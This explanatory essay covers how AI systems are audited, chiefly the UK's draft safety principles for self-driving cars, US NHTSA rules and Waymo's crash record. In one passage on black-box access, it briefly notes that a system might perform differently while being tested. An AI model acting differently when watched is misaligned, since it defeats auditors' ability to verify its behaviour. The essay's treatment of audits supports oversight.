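# Which properties AI audits should verify in driving, credit and trading, and who should choose them

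## What does it mean to audit an AI system for a property?

An AI audit is a systematic check of an artificial intelligence system against a stated claim, expectation or standard. Someone independent of the system's builders does it, so that others can hold them to account. The idea comes from older practices. Accountants audit companies' books, inspectors audit aircraft makers and food plants, and since the 1960s social scientists have run audit studies to test whether employers and lenders obey civil rights law. Some AI audits are now compulsory. Since 2023, employers in New York City have needed a recent independent bias audit before using software to screen job candidates.

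The properties an auditor checks depend on what the system is used for. A self-driving car can hit someone, a credit model can turn down the wrong people, and a trading algorithm can keep placing orders after a market has stopped behaving normally. The properties at stake are usually called safety, fairness and robustness. Each term is too vague to test as it stands, so much of an audit consists of defining it.

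### What separates an audit from a developer's own tests

People use the term "audit" loosely. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, an "audit" in a law may be a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes its definition from the book *Auditing AI* (Marquand House Collective, 2026), which defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation" of what people claim about an AI system, expect of it, or require of it under some standard.

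That wording covers what auditors examine but not who they are. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition, under which an assessment is an audit only if it is independent, names a concrete target, measures that target against explicit expectations, and aims, openly or implicitly, at accountability. Their test of independence is fairly mild, since auditors may work for the same company as the engineers if the two groups are operationally separate. When a product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos prefers to call this an "evaluation" or "assurance".

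Labels for auditors can mislead because papers define them differently. Suppose a company hires a consultancy to audit its model. Birhane and colleagues would call the consultancy an internal auditor because it has a contract with the company. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, would call it external and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists and others whom the company does not hire. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, uses terms that are harder to misread: first-party for in-house work, second-party for contracted work and third-party for independent work. Finding out who chose and paid the auditor is safer than relying on the label in an audit report.

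Evidence suggests that independence matters. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reports scored near zero on environmental, privacy and labour effects, and one interviewee from a for-profit developer described a reluctance to draw attention to risks. Interviewees also described a shortage of meaningful tests and of staff to run them, so not all of the omissions are strategic. Audits in older industries must meet stricter requirements than AI developers usually face. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) explains that an aerospace audit needs an outside auditor, a traceable process under a recognised standard, and tests at the same level as the fault in question. Its review of 58 documents on auditing AI systems beyond the model itself found large gaps against those requirements. Nearly two-thirds proposed a way of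 auditing rather than applying an existing one.

An accountability audit produces information that a regulator, a court or the public can act on. An early case concerned SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines built for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were repeatedly missing from its search results. They had no authority over SABRE, but they compiled data on the pattern. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which did have authority, opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned this "display bias". Danaé Metaxa recounts the episode in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026).

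Courts can use audits too. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines software that US crime laboratories use to judge whether a suspect's DNA could be part of a crime-scene sample. Before using the software on real cases, a laboratory must test it and establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has shown that the software performs acceptably. A judge can apply this limit without understanding the software. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, federal courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range.

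Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators, law firms and others, and found that only a subset led to the accountability the auditors wanted. Even an excellent audit may change nothing if nobody with power over the system acts on it.

### From a claim to a verdict

Every audit has the same five steps, whether or not the auditor writes them down. The auditor first settles on a target property, the quality to verify, and then on a measure, the quantity or observation that stands in for that quality. The third step is to set a threshold, the value of the measure that separates passing from failing. The auditor then gathers evidence and reaches a verdict.

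The claim "this system is safe" leaves much undecided when the system is a chatbot that people consult on abortion law. Metaxa's group at the University of Pennsylvania tested chatbots on this subject, and the results illustrate the problem.

**Target property.** *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines safety as functioning in a way that avoids significant harm. But a chatbot can do several kinds of harm, such as misstating the law, exposing a user's questions to someone else, or worsening the state of a person in distress. Metaxa's group tested for misstatements, so a chatbot that did well on their test could still leak users' conversations.

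**Measure.** The group compiled the law of all 50 states, including limits by week of pregnancy and exceptions such as sexual assault. They then collected thousands of chatbot answers to questions that real people might ask, and counted how many matched the law. They also estimated that more than 1.3 million pregnant people could be getting wrong information at any given time. Two chatbots with the same error rate can differ on this second measure, because errors about populous states will mislead more people.

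The chatbots' average accuracy was around 78%, ranging from 44% in North Dakota to 99% in Vermont, and it tended to be lower where the law was more restrictive. If an auditor set the threshold at 75%, the chatbots would pass on the national average but fail if they had to meet it in every state. An auditor can't determine from the data which rule is right.

The auditor has to decide how much testing is enough and who loses when the results are unclear. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn it. In an invented example, a chatbot must be at least 95% accurate and answers 18 of 20 independent questions correctly. If the auditor presumes compliance, the chatbot passes, because one with a true accuracy of 95% would do that badly or worse about 26% of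 the time. It fails if the auditor presumes non-compliance, and even 20 correct answers would not be enough, since a chatbot exactly at the threshold gets a perfect score 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). To overturn that presumption at the customary 5% level, it would need 59 correct answers in a row.

An audit's result also depends on the data used. New York's hiring rules require auditors to use records of real candidates when there are enough of them, and forbid auditors to infer a missing race or sex, so candidates who did not state their race are left out of the racial comparison.

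A verdict of "safe" is a much stronger claim than "gave the correct answer to 78% of these questions, in these versions, on these dates". An auditor has to decide how far to go beyond the numbers and what restrictions to attach, though a vague standard can let auditors avoid that decision. Jin and colleagues compared five laboratories' reports on the DNA software with ASB 018, the American standard for such tests, and found that all five could count as compliant. The standard's drafters wanted laboratories to restrict use of the software in light of the failures they observed, but the reports neither described errors as failures nor set any such restrictions. They could still count as compliant because the standard has vague requirements, such as to "address" or "consider" a matter. This is worrying because judges may take compliance as a sign of quality. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court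 counted it in favour of admitting the evidence.

### Safety, fairness and robustness are separate

Safety concerns harm, and fairness concerns how a system's benefits and mistakes are distributed among people. A fair system does not treat some people worse, or make mistakes about them more often, because of their group, unless there is a good justification. Lawyers and statisticians define fairness formally in several ways, and in consumer credit a system can meet one definition while failing another. A robust system keeps working properly when inputs or conditions differ from what its builders expected, including when someone is trying to break it.

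A system can have one of these properties and lack another. A language model may be safe in an ordinary chat, where it refuses harmful requests, but not robust, because it contributes to harm once a developer connects it to other software and lets it work through a long series of steps. Brundage and colleagues warn of this. A program that recommends the same dangerous overdose to every patient is fair in the sense above but unsafe. A CV-screening tool might be robust but unfair if it gives a candidate the same score however the CV is laid out or phrased, but always scores women lower. So the statement that a system "passed an audit" means little unless it specifies the property.

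### Auditing the system and auditing the organisation

Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues attribute the crashes in large part to failures of integration: Boeing deployed updated control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked the training to counter its errors. Inspecting one component at a time is a poor way to find such failures, but AI testing mostly happens at the component level. Davis and colleagues cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI applied to the model alone and only 3% to the full system.

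A system audit examines what a product does, ideally with its filters, connected tools and human users in place. Users belong in the test because they can affect the result. The DNA software's output, for example, depends heavily on the analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. A process audit examines how the organisation tests and approves releases, who can stop one, and how it handles incidents. Brundage and colleagues think auditors of the leading AI developers should treat the whole company as the main object of the audit. They argue that an auditor can assess the tested product correctly and still misjudge the company, which may run a riskier model internally or protect its public service well but its research servers badly.

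The argument is persuasive for a company with dozens of models, but it does not make process audits a substitute for testing. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so good procedures are weak evidence about any particular product.

Tests before deployment are the only responsible way to study rare or dangerous situations, and they let an auditor try cases that have not yet arisen, though they rely on a guess about how people will use the system. Monitoring after deployment uses records of real use instead, but it finds some faults only after they have hurt someone. *FLARE-AI* describes a proposal to gather such records by pooling reports from users who run into problems.

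Even an accurate finding goes out of date, because a developer can change a system's instructions, loosen a filter or connect a new tool without altering the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

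### What the auditor is allowed to see

Auditors have black-box access when they can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and white-box access when they can also inspect the model's internal workings. Grey-box access lies in between, and may include the model's intermediate reasoning or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the model's parameters to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every part.

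| Access | What an auditor can learn | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | How this system behaves on cases the auditor chooses, including hypothetical ones | Why it behaves that way; what its builders knew or intended |
| Training data | Which groups or situations are missing or over-represented | How the finished system behaves |
| Training procedure | What the builders set the system to optimise | How the finished system behaves |
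| Model internals | Weaknesses that ordinary queries miss; whether further training strips out safeguards | The builders' reasoning |
| Documents and staff | Who approved what, and how decisions are made in practice | Whether the product matches the paperwork |

Facebook's news feed illustrates the third row. Around 2017, one of the formulas that ranked posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts which drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it.

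Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor needs. Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit and think full access is often unnecessary. Black-box access protects trade secrets and lets an auditor run the same test on many different systems. Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors with access to a model's internals can mount stronger attacks on it and interpret it more thoroughly, and that documents and data from its development help them design better-targeted tests. The disagreement is smaller than that title suggests, because Cen and Alur accept that auditors cannot establish intent or good practice with certainty from outputs, and much of US law depends on intent. Inputs and outputs may well be enough to verify a claim about error rates, but they are not enough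 to verify that a company took reasonable care.

Black-box results show how a system would behave in practice only if the version tested is the version in use and the system does not perform differently when someone is testing it. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they write that such results are guaranteed to be faithful. Brundage and colleagues include checks for both conditions in the second of their four levels of assurance. The first level involves a few weeks or months of mostly black-box testing. The second takes at least months and adds grey-box access, internal records and staff interviews. In January 2026 they judged that the third and fourth levels, which are meant to rule out deliberate deception by the company, were not yet feasible. Audits at the first two levels are more likely to catch a company's honest mistakes than fraud.

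## What does "safe" mean for a self-driving car?

Great Britain is trying to define how well a car must drive before it may drive itself. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State for Transport can authorise a car only if it can travel autonomously, legally and safely. A car travels autonomously when its own equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in case they need to step in. It travels legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, and safely if it meets "an acceptably safe standard".

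That last definition is nearly circular, so the Act requires the minister to publish a statement of safety principles to make it more specific. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would be without those cars. Cars could meet the first aim without meeting the second. For example, if driverless taxis drew passengers away from buses, which are much safer than motor vehicles as a whole, casualties could rise even if every taxi drove as well as a careful person.

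The Department for Transport published a draft statement of safety principles in June, in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government had not published a final version by early December. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in a ministerial statement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, that the final text should reach it in 2027. The minister cannot authorise any car under the Act until both Houses approve that text.

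### Three benchmark drivers

Comparing a self-driving car with human drivers requires a benchmark driver, real or idealised, whom the car has to match. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, list three candidate standards "in descending order of safety" in their joint 2022 report on self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, and safer than the average driver.

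The order is less certain than it looks. The figures below are invented, and show crashes per million miles.

| Driver | Crashes this driver causes | Crashes others cause | All crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Competent and careful human | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Hard-braking car | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Smooth car | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Middling car | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Suppose an auditor counts all of a car's crashes when comparing it with the careful driver or the average driver, but only the crashes it causes when applying the fault-accident standard. The hard-braking car stops abruptly for shadows, and other drivers run into it. It passes the fault-accident standard because it is never at fault, and it beats the average driver but not the careful one. The smooth car has the fewest crashes in the table and beats both drivers, but it fails the fault-accident standard.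 The middling car passes only the comparison with the average driver.

Some developers preferred the average driver as the standard. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, called that a realistic goal, and Five AI warned that too high an initial bar would deny the public the benefits of the technology. But the average includes people who drive drunk or while looking at a phone. Society treats their crashes as crimes. Between 2009 and 2018, courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving. The Law Commissions pointed out that under a low standard, an occasional crash as bad as a drunk driver's would become an acceptable part of running a self-driving fleet.

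The standard of a careful and competent driver avoids this problem, and British courts already use it to decide whether someone has driven carelessly or dangerously. But the standard describes an idealised driver, for whom there are no crash statistics.

### Ten principles about behaviour

The department's answer was to describe what a careful and competent driver does. The draft contains ten principles, under which a self-driving car should:

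1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code, including temporary restrictions such as roadworks;
2. keep control at all times, even when something unexpected happens;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather, and keep safe margins;
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions clearly;
6. improve road safety for all, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users;
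7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision;
8. interact safely with the emergency services and respond to their instructions;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it will operate.

Engineers call the limits in principle 9 the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. Under principle 10, a developer that compares its car with human drivers must use a benchmark that represents sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers in comparable places. Some American states have more than four times Britain's rate of road deaths, so a car that matched drivers there could be a poor one by British standards.

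There are good reasons to judge a self-driving car by its behaviour. Driving examiners already judge people this way, and two British agencies have adapted the examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach, with a benchmark of a driver good enough to start training as an examiner. Testers can also observe behaviour before a car goes into service, and bad behaviour often shows up before anyone is hurt. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. An auditor who looked only at injuries might miss both problems.

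The Department for Transport considers that if cars behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers, but it offers little evidence for this. A person who passes a driving test has a great deal of ordinary understanding that the examiner never checks and that a machine may lack. In the department's summary of responses to its 2025 call for evidence, some respondents also warned that self-driving cars may vary less than people do and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. A person who misreads an unusual junction is only one risky driver, but if a fleet's software misreads it, every car in the fleet may do so on every trip.

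The principles also fall short of a test because they name target properties but provide hardly any measures and no thresholds. They mention "safe margins", for example, without giving a distance. Some principles can conflict, as when a car must break a traffic rule to let an ambulance through. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles call for evidence* accepted that careful drivers sometimes have to do this. The Act requires the minister to have "particular regard" to the principles, which leaves room to weigh one against another when they conflict. That flexibility could also lead to the problem seen with the DNA software, where vague wording let laboratories comply without restricting its use. Much will depend on the detailed authorisation process, on which the department has yet to consult.

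### What the principles leave out

The department considered three other principles but left them out: the ability to drive without human monitoring, cyber resilience and explainability. It regarded the first as implicit because the Act's definition of autonomous travel already covers it.

Cyber resilience is the ability to withstand hacking. The department wants to address it through UN Regulation 155, which the government plans to make compulsory in type approval, the check on a new model before it goes on sale. Critics replied that type approval takes place at a fixed point while attackers keep changing their methods, and that the regulation was written for cars with human drivers. Explainability is the ability to establish why a car acted as it did. The department expects it to help regulators and accident investigators, and has said the wider regulatory framework may include requirements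 for it. Those who wanted it in the statement argued that people will not trust a car whose decisions nobody can explain.

Moving cyber resilience elsewhere seems reasonable, because protection against hackers is a different skill from driving and already has its own regulation. The case for moving explainability is weaker as long as coverage elsewhere is only a possibility.

The draft also leaves software updates, seatbelts, passengers' wellbeing and the handover from car to human driver to other rules, which narrows what "safe" means. One respondent cited an American incident in which two men stopped a driverless car and harassed the woman travelling alone in it, though the car may have made no driving errors. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes passenger safety and safeguarding among the criteria for consenting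 to driverless passenger services in London. An auditor who checked a car against only the ten principles could report that it drives safely, but not that it is safe to ride in or hard to hack.

### Safer for whom?

Self-driving cars could reduce the total number of casualties and still make the roads more dangerous for cyclists. According to figures Transport for London gave the Law Commissions, 3,147 pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were killed or seriously injured in London in 2019, compared with 575 car occupants. If self-driving cars halved the figure for occupants but raised the figure for everyone else by 5%, there would be about 288 fewer casualties inside cars and 157 more outside them. The total would fall by about 130, but the additional casualties would mostly be people who had not chosen to use the technology.

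Principle 6 addresses this by adding fairness to what is otherwise a safety standard. The Law Commissions expected the standard to ensure that no existing group of road users faced greater risks than it does now. The Department for Transport likewise writes that better overall safety should not put any group at greater risk. But the principle's wording is weaker, because it guards only against a "disproportionate" increase in risk and does not define what the increase should be proportionate to. In the London example, a developer could argue that a 5% increase is proportionate if casualties inside cars are halved. A rule against any increase would block that argument, although for a small group such as horse riders it could take years to tell a real increase from chance.

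The department was thinking of groups of road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians, but many respondents to the call for evidence were worried about whether a car's sensors and software would recognise people with darker skin, wheelchair users or small children as reliably as other people. A separate legal duty requires the minister to consider equality between groups defined by characteristics such as race, age and disability. An auditor would therefore need results broken down by these characteristics as well as by type of road user.

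### Why there is no number

Several people suggested a numerical standard, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or matching the record of the safest few per cent. The department rejected this for now, for three main reasons.

The first reason is a shortage of data. The minister has to decide before a car is in wide use, when British trials are too small to produce statistically significant crash rates. Collisions can also only be counted after they happen, so nobody can know at the time of authorisation whether the car will meet the target. The second reason is that the benchmark is uncertain. Risk varies with the type of road, official statistics may not capture every kind of collision, and some police forces have had problems recording them, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Finally, the government would have to choose a figure that was neither too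 lax nor unachievable. The Law Commissions had received suggestions ranging from 5% to 75% better than human drivers.

These are strong reasons not to make a number a condition of authorisation, but much weaker reasons to have no number at all. The Law Commissions knew that crash rates would be hard to measure before cars were on the road, but recommended a measurable standard anyway because they expected it to be used mainly afterwards. The Act requires the minister to report every year on how the self-driving fleet is performing. If no one sets a failure threshold in advance, a minister who has already authorised the cars can interpret a disappointing year generously. The department is still working out how it will monitor the fleet, so it could include a threshold in those plans.

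### Objective tests in the United States

American regulators have also chosen to judge safety by how the car behaves, but the law requires them to be more precise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, announced in March 2026 that it had begun work on performance requirements for automated driving. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that a federal vehicle safety standard must be practicable and stated in objective terms. The planned rule would include repeatable tests of "behavioral competencies" and metrics to predict and track safety outcomes, according to its Office of Management and Budget entry. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told reporters that a manufacturer should be able to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

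An American manufacturer would therefore get a clearer answer than a British one, whose car has to satisfy a minister's overall judgement. But developers can tune a car to tests they know in advance, and situations that no test covers go unexamined. The British minister can at least object to a danger that the drafters never thought of.

Both schemes being compared are still unfinished. Morrison hopes to complete the rule before President Trump's term ends. Meanwhile, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and its follow-up on those reports contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. It is also revising rules written for human drivers, such as those on windscreen wipers. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports further equipment proposals in October. NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped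 Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) would have created a voluntary national scheme for evaluating and overseeing self-driving vehicles, but the agency withdrew it in June 2026.

In June 2026, China and the United States both voted for UN rules on automated driving that require manufacturers to submit a safety case and monitor their cars in use. The general benchmark in the draft regulation was a competent and careful human driver, which is also the benchmark Britain uses.

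### Is a careful driver good enough?

The Act allows a standard "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers, and the department chose the minimum. Many respondents thought this too low. They thought matching good human drivers would mean accepting roughly the present number of deaths, and was an unambitious target for a machine that never drinks or gets tired. Others had told the Law Commissions that people expect more safety when they entrust their lives to someone else. Pedestrians are also put at risk, without having agreed to it.

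The department replies that a higher standard would delay cars that could prevent injuries, because developers would face longer checks and demands beyond the UN rules. It adds that nobody has defined a driver who is better than careful and competent, and that the behaviours people suggested for such a driver mostly repeated those already listed for a careful and competent one. ITS UK, an industry body, supports the draft as a "strong and sensible foundation" in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

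Whether delay does more harm than good depends on what happens after authorisation. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 1,000 people a year on some set of roads, cars available now would injure 800, and a stricter standard would hold them back for five years until they injured only 400. Waiting would lead to 1,000 more injuries over those five years. If the early cars would have improved just as fast in service, the delay prevents no injuries in return. But if developers stop improving their cars once they have permission, the lower standard leads to 400 extra injuries every year from then on, and the stricter standard makes up for the delay within two and a half years of its cars arriving. The example favours the department because it assumes that self-driving cars replace all human driving at once. Early fleets will be small, so waiting would forgo fewer benefits.

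The department's own evidence is also in some tension with its caution. It cites Waymo's crash record as far better than that of human drivers in general, which suggests that at least one company might meet a tougher standard. However, those results come from American roads and do not compare Waymo with a careful British driver.

A government could start with the careful driver as the standard and raise it later, which would allow early deployment while giving developers a reason to keep improving. The Law Commissions suggested requiring a percentage improvement every five years, but the draft has no timetable for raising the standard. Under the Act, a revised statement takes effect after 40 days unless either House of Parliament objects.

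## How can an auditor test whether a self-driving car is safe?

An auditor can judge a self-driving car by its crash record on public roads, its performance in situations that testers choose, and its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car is acceptably safe for a stated use. Crash records measure real harm, but they build up slowly and contain little information about rare situations. Tests can cover rare situations, but only those that somebody thinks of. A safety case can combine all the evidence, but the developer writes it, so its value depends on who checks it.

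### How many miles are enough?

Deaths matter most, but they are rare enough to be hard to study. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is e^(−rm). An auditor who wants 95% confidence that the true rate is below r needs this chance to be 5% or less, so the fleet has to drive about 3/r miles without a death. American roads had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023, so a fleet would need roughly 240 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower.

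Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this calculation famous in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a slightly lower death rate and arrived at 275 million miles, which 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover in about twelve and a half years. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving alone.

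That is still true for a new company, but Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This total is not necessarily enough, because the 240 million figure applies only if nobody has died in any crash involving the fleet, whoever caused it. One death raises the requirement to about 376 million miles, and two raise it to 500 million. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for taxis that mostly use city streets. Waymo itself considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths.

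An auditor can get an answer much sooner from injury crashes, because they are far more common than fatal ones. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers are involved in an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 38 in ten million miles. A car with a fifth of that rate would have seven or eight, and chance alone would almost never produce so large a gap. But injuries are indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could avoid most minor collisions and still be prone to an unusual kind of high-speed crash.

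### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes crashes that other drivers caused.

| Type of crash | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
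|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The cars also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than the benchmark, and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

The last row of the table is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 implied by the benchmark. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms that it was, and marks the severity as unknown when it cannot get the report in time. Missing reports could make the record look better than it is, though even six serious crashes would still be a reduction of about 90%.

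Waymo's crash counts come from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers use police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties. They keep only passenger vehicles, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. The choice of place matters because the benchmark injury rate in San Francisco is nearly three times that in Los Angeles. The researchers also raise the human injury rate because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

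Waymo has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own cars, but there are some safeguards. The method has appeared in peer-reviewed papers, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, although they still rely largely on Waymo for the mileage and the first account of each crash. The insurer Swiss Re has also worked with Waymo on studies of a separate source of data, insurance claims. One study, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than for recent human-driven models, so the age of the vehicles explains little of the difference.

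Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that crash counts alone are not enough for an informed judgement of safety, and asked the agency to make companies report their mileage too. The organisation also wants reports to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain (the conditions it is designed to drive in) and whether remote staff were helping it.

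### What the averages leave out

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average human driver on these streets. But it does not show that they match Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, because nobody knows how many miles such people drive or how often they crash. To match Waymo, careful and competent drivers would need 82% fewer injury crashes than average, counting crashes that others cause. That seems unlikely, but the data do not rule it out.

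The figures also pool many versions of the software. Two earlier Waymo analyses, one covering 220 million miles (Waymo 2026) and the other 170 million, found the same 82% reduction in injury crashes. Each total includes the miles in the one before, so a recent decline in safety could be hard to see. Suppose an update doubled the injury rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. The cars would still be much safer than human drivers, and detecting the change with reasonable confidence would take about a month at four million miles a week. An auditor who has to approve the update can't wait for that evidence.

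An auditor should also compare crashes by type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The totals do not show which vehicle hit the other, so an auditor would want to read the individual reports to see whether the cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them.

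Critics also object that crash counts miss some dangerous behaviour. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such a delay could lead to a death without any collision. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data on human drivers omit such vehicles too. This exclusion makes the comparison fairer but limits what it can show about safety.

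### California's freeway ban

In November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a stretch of US Route 101 that was closed for construction near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling their operation an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and that the company had then accepted restrictions and made corrections. A recall followed in June, covering nearly 4,000 robotaxis.

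Waymo told Newsweek that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

All of this is consistent with the 82% figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes. But the problem might not show up even in a statistic that included construction closures. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 passes through a closure, and that a self-driving car is 100 times as likely as a human driver to have an injury crash there. Over 271 million miles, the cars would drive about 2,700 miles through closures and have about one additional injury crash. Waymo's total would rise from 182 to 183, and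 the reduction would still be 82%. The people exposed to the extra danger would mostly be construction workers.

The regulator was right to act before anyone was hurt. It had seen the same error recur after a recall meant to prevent it, which is good evidence that the fix had failed.

### Testing chosen situations

A tester can stage a construction closure without waiting for one to appear on the road. The tester first describes the situation, such as a closed freeway lane at night, and lists what can vary: the spacing of the cones, a missing sign, rain, a lorry that hides the first few cones, or a worker waving traffic across. A simulator runs the driving software through thousands of combinations and records whether the car stays out of the closed lane and how close it comes to the worker. The tester then stages some of the same cases on a track with a real car and compares the results.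 If the car starts braking 60 metres before the cones in the simulator but only 35 metres before them on the track, the simulated passes are weak evidence that the car is safe until someone explains the difference.

By the same arithmetic as for deaths, 300 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the car fails less than 1% of the time, but only for the mix of closures the tester generated. Even a million runs will not reveal a fault caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as the way wet cones reflect headlights.

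Simulation has an important advantage over crash statistics because it can include an idealised human driver. Waymo compares its software in simulated conflicts with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the hazard. This model is much closer to Britain's standard than the average driver is. However, the value of the comparison depends on how accurately the model represents a good driver. In some simple models, the human either brakes fully or does nothing, which leaves out a defensive driver who would have slowed down earlier. A car could outperform such a model and still drive less carefully than a good human.

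Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is encouraging evidence about deaths, which Waymo's cars have driven too few miles on real roads to measure reliably. However, Waymo ran the study itself, and a sample of human crashes can't reveal mistakes that people rarely make, such as following one another into a closed construction site.

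The choice of scenarios matters as much as the score, so a developer should not choose them alone or know all of them in advance. The European Union's approval law for driverless cars (EUR-Lex) sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging simulator results. European approval authorities also run their own tests, and the EU's Joint Research Centre has published guidance for these (JRC, 2025). An authority that keeps some scenarios secret and changes them each year will learn more than one that repeats a published list.

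### Checking a safety case

A safety case starts with a broad claim, for example that the car poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed to drive in. The developer breaks this into narrower claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. One might be that the car stays out of closed lanes, which the developer could support with simulations, track tests and records from the road.

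The auditor's job is to look for flaws in the developer's argument. The developer may have overlooked a hazard or relied on test results from an earlier version of the software. The argument may also depend on a false assumption, for example that construction crews always report closures in time for the company to update its maps. An auditor should also ask what would make the developer withdraw a claim. After May, Waymo could have committed to suspending freeway service everywhere if its cars entered another closure. Instead, its nationwide pause came days after California's order.

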